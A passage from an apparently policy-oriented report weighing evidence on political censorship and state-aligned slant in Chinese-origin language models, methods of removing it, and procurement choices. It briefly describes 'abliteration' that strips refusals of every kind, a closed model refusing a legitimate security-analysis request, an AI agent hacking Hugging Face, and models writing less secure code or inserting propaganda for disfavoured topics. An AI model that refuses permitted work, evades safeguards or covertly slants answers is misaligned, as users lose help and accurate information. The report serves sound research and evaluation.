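The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tried to separate some of these causes in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five others, aiming for 100 conversations with each.

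| Model | Developer's country | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | between 0% and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | United States | 2023, 2025 | 0% |

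The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model.

The results on accuracy were less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models, but the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was only about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A regulator is unlikely to have asked for that answer, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from sparse knowledge as well as from filtering.

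Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive subjects that people in China could look up on Baidu. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or if Chinese customers wanted a different kind of product, the gap should have been about as large as on the other questions. Weak ability and general caution are therefore poor explanations for most of the difference.

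The less sensitive questions cannot rule out censored training text as the cause, because censors remove sensitive subjects from that text too. To test this explanation, Pan and Xu compared models' answers in Chinese and English. All the models they could test in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as we would expect if censored Chinese text were a cause, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This is evidence against training text being the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule that out, because a Chinese developer may use far more Chinese text than a foreign one, and the effects could carry over into the model's English answers.

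The way refusals were counted also matters. An answer counted as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". The count therefore includes some answers where the model really did not know, and it would leave out a long stock statement praising the government.

Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. They tested each model at one point in time, and Chinese and American developers differ in much besides the law. The five foreign models also come from only two developers, OpenAI and Meta, since the "uncensored" Llama is a modified version of Meta's. ChatGLM offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because the tested version predates the 2023 regulation. It refused least of the four Chinese models and wrote the longest answers. But ChatGLM also came out of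 a university, which could equally explain its openness.

The paper's most direct evidence of state influence comes from China's internet regulator, which ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This shows that officials do get developers to change their products, but the campaign can't explain BaiChuan's 60%, which Pan and Xu measured two years earlier.

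### Changing only the country in the request

Comparisons between countries can also depend heavily on which models researchers include. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, first compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The Chinese models' refusal rate, relative to the American models', was 18 points higher on political requests than on other harmful requests of similar severity. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least that large. When the researchers left out two of the American models, the gap disappeared.

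They then compared each model's responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

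General caution and weak ability cannot explain a difference that appears when only the place names change. Three of the four Chinese models were also willing to classify requests by how much they would help people organise, and they correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical requests as not helping people organise. These three models could distinguish criticism from organising, but the Chinese models as a group still refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved no organising.

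The Chinese models' refusals fit a political explanation. The models refused about 60% of requests for help organising people and 33% of requests that only involved expressing an opinion. The difference remained when the activity supported the government (54% and 24%). Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. A company that only wanted to avoid offending the government would have little reason to refuse help with a pro-government rally.

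Liu and colleagues still don't claim that regulation caused the pattern, because they observed only the models' behaviour and not the decisions behind it. American models showed a weaker form of the pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Chinese regulators did not approve those models, so they must have learned to refuse requests about China in some other way.

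### State media in the training text

Training text is one possible route for the state to influence a model. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this route in several steps.

The researchers first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some were newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with those articles. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching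 pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had memorised the same material. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

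Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by using Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They gave separate copies extra training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on general Chinese web pages. Nearly 80% of the time, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects, so the change did not come merely from training on more Chinese. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on web pages both answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese and, to some extent, English.

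The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect in practice. The text a model is trained on last has extra influence on its answers, and here that text was the propaganda. A commercial developer would mix it with trillions of words of other text. The researchers give the same caution in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

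If training text matters, other countries with controlled media should show a similar effect in their own languages. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the one that favoured its government. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

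This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, so the models' weak ability in those languages could be part of the explanation. But the researchers did not find the same trend when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which is hard to explain by weak ability alone. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models.

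### One language in two scripts

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, tested only Western models: two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, plus Meta's Llama 3.2. It asked the models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners, in both Simplified and Traditional characters, so that only the script changed. It also asked about 491 random nouns as a control.

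When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described mass camps and genocide. The refugee could therefore get an evasive answer from the American model the city is considering just by writing in Simplified characters.

Ahmed and colleagues compared refusals, strength of opinion and word associations in the two scripts. They also trained a classifier to distinguish text in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from text in Chinese Wikipedia, and it correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles. They report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models.

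That conclusion relies on a generous rule. The researchers ran several tests on each model without correcting for the number of tests, and they counted a difference in refusals as evidence whichever script had more. Overall, the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), the opposite of what one would expect from mainland censorship. When the researchers questioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chinese, the two measures that differed between scripts on sensitive subjects also differed on the random nouns.

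The evidence is better for GPT-4o. It refused more often in Simplified Chinese, and the classifier more often labeled its Simplified answers as censored, but neither difference appeared for the nouns. These models are now old, but Ozerov found that most newer ones give answers more favorable to Beijing in Simplified Chinese, which suggests that the effect has lasted.

### How much a model's origin reveals

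State influence can therefore reach a model whose developer has never dealt with the state in question. It can also come through a model's knowledge of foreign law. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models for material criticising political leaders. Nearly all the models' developers were American, and the testers were in Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. Llama 4 Maverick explained one refusal by saying that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can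 evidently avoid such refusals.

An evaluator should put the same questions about China to every candidate model, including American ones, in each language and script that callers will use. It also makes sense to record other possible sources of state influence, such as the languages in the training text and any model whose outputs the developer used.

Someone who thinks origin should count heavily can accept all this and reply that the effect is much larger in Chinese models. The evidence on refusals supports this. The Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and no foreign model refused more than 3%. In Liu and colleagues' test, naming China raised refusals by about 60 points in Chinese models and 23 in American ones. Waight and colleagues found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both English and Chinese, although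 this measures how consistent the difference was, not its size.

A model's country of origin predicts slant in its answers less well than it predicts refusals. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese and two foreign models, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive photographs. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that advanced the government's account, and the effect appeared in every model. (Tripling the odds would turn a 10% chance into 25%.) Chinese models gave such answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as foreign ones, depending on which AI judge marked them. The language of the question therefore mattered about as much as the developer's country. A city that chose an American model would probably see far fewer refusals, but it would still have to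 check the model's answers to questions in Chinese.

### Testing one model before and after approval

None of these studies compares the same model with and without pressure from the state. Researchers could do this most directly by testing one model just before and just after its developer put it through the Chinese security assessment, asking both versions the same sensitive and harmless questions in several languages. Suppose censored answers rose from 12% to 40% on the sensitive questions, while evasive answers rose from 4% to 6% on the harmless ones. A general increase in caution would explain about 2 points of the 28-point rise, leaving about 26 specific to the sensitive subjects.

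Companies know the rules in advance, so a developer may already have trained the model to pass. The two versions would then behave alike, and the study would wrongly suggest that the law had no effect. To avoid this, researchers would need copies from before the developer added any political training, like the base version of Qwen2.5 used in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

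Developers also change many things between versions. Researchers could partly allow for this because companies went through the process on different dates. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed it in 2024, so a study could compare models that had just been through it with models still waiting. The study would need to measure more than refusals, because Yang and colleagues found that refusals fell across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen while answers favouring the state's account rose.

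A developer could run a cleaner experiment by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with the developer's political training examples and one without. Any difference between the copies beyond chance would come from those examples, and the developer's correspondence with regulators would show whether officials had asked for them. Chinese developers have little reason to publish the results or the correspondence.

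Outsiders can at least compare old open-weight models. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, released ChatGLM2 in June 2023, before the regulation took effect, and ChatGLM3 that October, after it did. Pan and Xu's questions are public, so putting them to both models would take little work. The two versions differ in other ways too, but they have much more in common than ChatGLM and BaiChuan do.

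## Whether the bias can be removed, and whether it affects other tasks

A model that fails a censorship test may still suit the city if someone can remove the bias, or if the bias doesn't affect the work the city needs. Several companies now publish repaired versions of Chinese models. A business that uses the originals for programming or accounting may assume that politics will never come up.

### Ways to change a model's answers

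The most direct way to remove the bias is further training. A developer collects questions that the model refuses or answers with slogans, writes factual answers, and trains the model to give them. The American search company Perplexity did this to R1 in February 2025 and called the result R1 1776. Its experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company used the list to gather 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered freely on a test set of more than 1,000 examples and reasoned about as well as the original. Researchers including Can Rager and David Bau later got refusals in line with Party policy from a compressed copy of one version of R1 1776, although the same technique did not work on the uncompressed copy.

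With distillation, a company instead trains a different model on the Chinese model's outputs. The new model starts with its own knowledge and tendencies, and a company that wants help with spreadsheets can leave politics out of the training data.

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to particular subjects or behaviours. Makers of "abliterated" models compare the activity when a model refuses with the activity when it complies, then edit the weights to remove the difference. This takes only a few hundred example questions, but it weakens refusals of every kind, including refusals to explain how to make explosives.

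Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a more specific target without setting out to look for politics. They recorded the activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same text, about 100 million tokens of it. They then trained a "crosscoder", a program that breaks this activity down into about 131,000 recurring features and rebuilds it from a few of them at a time. The program had to keep three lists of features, one for each model and one that both models shared:

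Qwen's activity ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

Llama's activity ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

One of the Qwen-only features corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers tested it by adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model wrote:

new activity = original activity + strength × feature pattern

A positive strength produced more censorship and more of the government's line on sensitive subjects, and a negative strength produced less of both. A second comparison found a similar feature in a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Llama had a feature for "American exceptionalism". Turning it up made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no clear effect.

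This is good evidence that a developer can adjust political behaviour in a small model without retraining it. One adjustment may not be enough, though, because the crosscoder also found several narrower pro-China features in Qwen, and suppressing only the broad one might leave the others active. The demonstrations also give only examples of changed answers, and a buyer would need to know how often the adjusted model still fails.

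### The hopeful results

The best removal figures come from companies that publish the modified models. Interpretic's edit of Qwen left 4 of 113 answers censored. Hirundo used extra training to make Qwen3-Coder "unlearn" its political behaviour. On Hirundo's set of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. This measure is stricter than a count of refusals because it includes slanted answers. But each company tested its own model, and nobody outside the companies had repeated either test by 1 November 2026.

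In July 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) described the most widely noticed result, from an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company. One of DeepSeek's models claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's outputs said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

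The headline is misleading because CTGT did not remove any censorship. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, explained the experiment's design on a programmers' forum, as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. GPT-OSS, an American model from OpenAI, learned only to solve financial problems from DeepSeek, and none of the training material touched on subjects that are sensitive in China. The experiment therefore tested whether an uncensored model would become censored by learning an unrelated task from a censored one.

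CTGT measured this with 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched those of human markers on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by about 45 points between the Chinese and foreign questions. Each model that learned from DeepSeek stayed within one point of the American model it started as.

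This should reassure a bank that wants to train an American model on DeepSeek's financial reasoning, but it offers little reassurance to a city that downloads Qwen or a company that trains its model on a Chinese model's answers on every subject. Starting with an American model did not prevent bias when DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that this model largely shared R1's political biases in programming work, and that the biases were often more extreme than in R1.

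Leaving politics out of the training data may also fail to stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's bias if the two models are closely related. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi et al., 2026) discusses "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up its teacher's unwanted traits from harmless training data. Earlier research, cgorlla acknowledges, would not predict this effect between models that began with different weights, such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. CTGT planned to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Qwen student, the combination in which inherited censorship is most likely.

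### Products built on Chinese models

Tests of finished products are more discouraging. With funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including both Chinese models and models that other companies had built on them. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that none was completely free of the Chinese state's "information guidance".

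One was from Abeja, a Japanese company that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and received 100 million yen (about $647,000) in government grants to develop AI models. Asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, its model briefly listed the allegations alongside Chinese government denials. In one answer, it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support Beijing's official position. It acknowledged Japan's control of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only the Japanese name, but when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

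NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer in English to a question about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When Colville and colleagues mistyped "its" as "it's", NurAI answered that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. They think typing errors can make a retrained model fall back on its original training. That is plausible, since the retraining examples probably contained few such errors, but a handful of questions isn't enough to establish it.

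"None was completely free" is also a very strict test, since a single slanted answer is enough to fail it. Some American models would fail too, because Ozerov found them occasionally repeating Party narratives. Colville and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and do not estimate how often each product failed. Abeja wanted a small model that was good at Japanese, and NurAI's makers wanted one that knew Islamic law. Their products show that ordinary adaptation leaves political bias behind, but not that a determined effort to remove it would fail.

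The researchers also tested models whose makers had tried to remove the censorship, and found that none had entirely succeeded. They attribute this to the cost of retraining and the knowledge of China it requires. European law may also discourage retraining. As Colville and colleagues read the AI Act, a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider, while one that deploys it unchanged does not. They suggest that the EU use its publicly funded computing centres to retrain Chinese models thoroughly and share the results. This would suit a city that can't afford to retrain a model itself.

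### Why slanted answers outlast refusals

The hopeful and doubtful results mostly measure different things. Refusals are easy to recognise and tend to use the same few phrases whatever the subject, so a developer can quickly collect examples and train against them. The facts are often already in the model, as R1's reasoning showed, so it can state them once it no longer refuses.

No single feature identifies a slanted answer. Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The answer contained no figure, included a warning against speculation, and described a swift government response. Someone who had never read about the collapsed schools might think it was a careful answer. To correct it, the trainer has to know what is missing, find reliable sources and write a better answer, then do the same for other subjects on which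 the developer trained the model to give tactful answers.

Some of the slant also comes from the training text, as Waight and colleagues' experiments with state media showed. Stopping a model from refusing does not teach it facts it never learned, and without them it may invent an answer.

An "uncensored" model can therefore answer freely and still repeat official claims. Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* reports that versions of R1 modified to remove censorship still generated the claim that Taiwan had been "part of China since ancient times". Even unmodified, Qwen2.5 shows a similar pattern. It discusses the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but its answers on religious freedom in Tibet follow the Party line. In his October 2026 tests, Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed fewer official positions than the originals,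 but that the old lean could "still creep out". So far, retraining has probably reduced the bias in some models without fully removing it.

### Testing a repaired model

A seller can report an impressive drop in refusals even if many of the new answers are propaganda. Suppose the city puts 200 sensitive questions to a model before and after treatment:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 120 | 4 |
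| Gives a slanted answer | 50 | 110 |
| Gives an acceptable answer | 30 | 86 |

The seller could truthfully advertise that refusals have fallen from 60% to 2%. But unacceptable responses have fallen only from 85% to 57%, and slanted answers, which callers are less likely to notice, have more than doubled. The city should ask for all three rows.

It should also write questions that the seller has never seen, in case the seller trained the model on published ones. Even if none of 300 new questions produces a bad answer, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for similar questions is still about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. This assumes that the 300 are a random sample of what callers might ask, which a written test can only approximate.

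The new questions should include typing errors, rival place names and every language the helpline will offer. The city also needs to test the copy it will install, because Colville and colleagues cite cases where compressing a retrained model brought the censorship back. If another company hosts the model, the tester should use the same host and settings before and after retraining, since hosts can run different versions under the same name.

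The city should then repeat its other tests. A crude method of removing the bias may also remove refusals that the city wants to keep, and Albergotti points out that if censorship is easy to remove, other safeguards are too. Rerunning the 500 questions from past callers would show whether the change had made the model worse at explaining housing benefit.

### Political words in a request for computer code

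The main evidence that the bias matters even to a buyer who never asks about politics comes from programming. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full R1 model itself, so DeepSeek's filters could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions that said who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It gave R1 each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated the security of the code, with about 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also marked.

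Without an added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable to attack. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning.

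These numbers are less certain than the size of the study suggests. The model wrote only 250 programs for each version of the instructions (50 tasks × 5 attempts), so the Tibet result is about 68 vulnerable programs against about 48. If the programs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared about 120 phrases with the baseline, and chance alone would put around six of them past the usual 5% threshold. Chance is unlikely to explain all the bad results, though, because the ones CrowdStrike highlights involve groups and places that Beijing is sensitive about.

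CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association also made its code worse. Researchers have seen a related effect, "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Another possibility is that any unusual detail in the instructions lowers the quality of the code. To check this, testers could name equally obscure groups that are not politically sensitive in China.

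*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, claims much more in its title than the evidence supports. It argues that R1 added the flaws only after it had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike describes that pattern for refusals, not security flaws.

Results for newer models are mixed. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May. When the models were told the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's programs rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

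Booz Allen is a large US government contractor, and the report argues for banning Chinese models from government work. Its technical appendix shows that refusals left only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs with code to score. If a model refuses more often for one client than another, comparing the remaining programs is not fair. Booz Allen also says that the Chinese models refused every request for tools aimed at China while accepting the same requests about Russia, but its chart shows average refusal rates of 80% or less.

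Hirundo also found that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American client, though its study named a US defence contractor instead of a government agency. It then tested unlearning as a repair, and the three main gaps between clients were no longer significant. But in another comparison, the repaired model still wrote significantly worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now responds more to the type of organisation than to its country. A company that writes software for a defence ministry, or for a Uyghur or Tibetan organisation, should therefore keep client names out of the instructions where it can, and test the finished program for flaws whichever model wrote it.

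### Russia, Ukraine and other foreign subjects

For a foreign ministry or a newsroom, the more important spillover is bias in answers about countries other than China. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek for its 2026 security report and concluded that the model conceals key information on Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes several of the answers. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, where Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022, DeepSeek referred vaguely to international concern and added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. Its answers on Estonian subjects became more evasive and ideological as the questions approached the present. It also described Chinese technology as safe without mentioning any known case of hacking.

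An Estonian intelligence service has reasons to emphasise such answers, but asking about Bucha is fair under any standard. Policy Genome, a non-profit group, put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models, including DeepSeek. The answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of DeepSeek's Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims or added misleading details. Seven questions are very few, and Russian state media in the training text could explain the result just as well as anything the Chinese government did.

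The widest evidence comes from CEIAS, which asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories in April 2026 and counted the answers in which material about China displaced the country in question. Excluding Taiwan, this happened in about one in ten English answers (551 of 5,760), and roughly two thirds of those dropped the original subject completely. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave an answer that soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

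The models differed widely on the ten most sensitive topics. Kimi failed 41% of the time in English and 83% in Mandarin. GLM-5 failed 8% of the time in English but 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5 failed about 14% of the time in both. A ministry that tested GLM-5 only in English would greatly underestimate its failure rate in Mandarin. CEIAS asked each question once and used Claude to mark the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, so a local copy might behave differently.

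Official language can also appear in tasks that aren't political research, as the Taiwan terms did in Ozerov's routine tasks. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi K2 Thinking for programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. In all six attempts, its first recommendation was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on similar trips. An editor could easily correct the cuisine answer, but a student looking for an exchange programme would have no reason to doubt the study tour.

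### Where nobody has found an effect

These problems have not been found in most everyday uses. In CEIAS's test, all four models gave clean answers about other countries' food, geography, history and education, and about most economic and technological subjects. CTGT's student models learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek without any measurable political change. R1 wrote good code when the instructions contained no sensitive words, and Kimi K2.5's code was no worse for the US government than for anyone else. No study described here has found that political training makes a Chinese model worse at arithmetic, summarising technical manuals or translating ordinary business letters.

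Researchers have not looked closely at many of these areas. Hirundo's task was the clearest of 11 cases, so the effect may be weak or absent in most programming work, but the other ten tasks received much less attention. A model's ordinary mistakes also make small effects hard to detect.

Nobody has published a test of whether political details affect advice about benefits. The city could run one by asking the model its 500 past questions twice, changing only a sentence that says where the caller comes from. If seriously wrong answers rose from 2% for a caller from Portugal to 5% for one from Xinjiang, 500 questions would probably be enough to detect the difference. A rise from 2% to 3% could easily be chance, and the city would need several thousand questions to be sure. It could avoid part of the problem by having its software remove a caller's nationality before the question reaches the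 model, unless the answer depends on it, as it does for the refugee.

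## Deciding how much weight the home state's censorship law should carry

The city has test results and perhaps a repaired copy of the model, but it still has to decide how much weight to give China's censorship law. Some people think the law should rule the model out whatever the tests show. Others think only the model's behaviour should count. A third view is that the law should matter more for some uses than for others.

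### The case for letting the law decide

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, contains the fullest argument for taking a model's origin seriously. Remler argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that produces it. The Communist Party treats its interests in sovereignty, security and development as non-negotiable. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services, and no company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse. Remler adds that wide use of Chinese models would spread Party ideology and create dependence on Chinese suppliers "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

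If Remler is right, a good test result offers limited reassurance, because the state can put pressure on the developer before the next version. Exclusion also takes less work than testing, since a small council can't test every new release but can find out in an afternoon where a company is based. The Taiwanese policy institute DSET also supports letting the law decide. Taiwan has more reason than most to take this view, because the law in question is China's and China claims the island.

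Governments have already applied this reasoning to other technologies. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the department found that Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to users' computers. Kaspersky objected that the department had relied on theoretical concerns instead of fully evaluating its products, but the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the products performed.

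A US rule from January 2025 bars certain connectivity and self-driving technology from cars if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied it. Under the EU's 2020 "toolbox" for 5G phone networks, governments were to consider whether a foreign state could interfere with a supplier, including through laws that lack democratic checks. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors.

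These decisions were about a state's power to make a company spy or sabotage, not about censorship. A company could do either secretly, long after passing a test. A censorship law mostly works through answers that users can see, so a buyer is much more likely to detect its effects. The intelligence laws are therefore a stronger argument for exclusion than the censorship law, although people often cite them together.

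The products differ too. Antivirus software can read everything on a computer and constantly receives updates from its maker, so it is more like a hosted service than a downloaded model. The vehicle rule exempts open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and modify. Open weights fit that exemption poorly, because people can modify them but can't read them as a programmer reads code. The 5G toolbox treats a supplier's home law as one factor alongside the supplier's ownership and product quality, so the law isn't necessarily decisive.

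Even Remler's recommendations are mostly for the US government to test Chinese models and share what it learns, for example by publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. They don't include a ban.

### Judging only what the model does

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that every capable model, American or Chinese, should face the same safety tests before it enters the US market, and should be withdrawn if later tests reveal a flaw. China would have little reason to object, because it already requires foreign developers to pass its own assessment before they serve the Chinese public.

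Part of this argument is that buyers can inspect and change open weights. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, the site's staff tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but it misclassified their request as a hacking attempt and refused. They then did the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own infrastructure, which a rule against Chinese models would have prevented.

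The AI industry supports access to these models, partly because many companies build on them. In July 2026, 179 companies signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights and supports safety tests for all capable models, but wants measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models.

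The other part of the argument is that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) put politically sensitive questions to models that European companies offer and collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. When asked in Chinese, Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, denied 69 times out of 70 that there were camps in Xinjiang. It never denied this in French or English, though it gave only ten answers in those languages. American models denied the camps in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, refused in Chinese to write tributes to the victims of Tiananmen, sometimes citing Chinese law.

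A jurisdiction rule would have approved both French models and sent the Mandarin-speaking refugee to one of them. But the same test shows that a model's origin is still informative. Mistral also hosts a version of the Chinese model GLM, which refused or gave propaganda in 64% of its Chinese answers and 47% of its English ones, whereas Mistral Medium did so mostly in one language.

Judging a model only by its behaviour is as reliable as the tests used. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, but a model could pass all three and still give the refugee Beijing's account of Xinjiang. Access to the weights is also of limited help, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and nobody can find a hidden instruction by reading through them. Meinhardt and colleagues know of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system,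 which is reassuring, but a well-hidden one would be hard to verify.

### Letting the weight depend on the use

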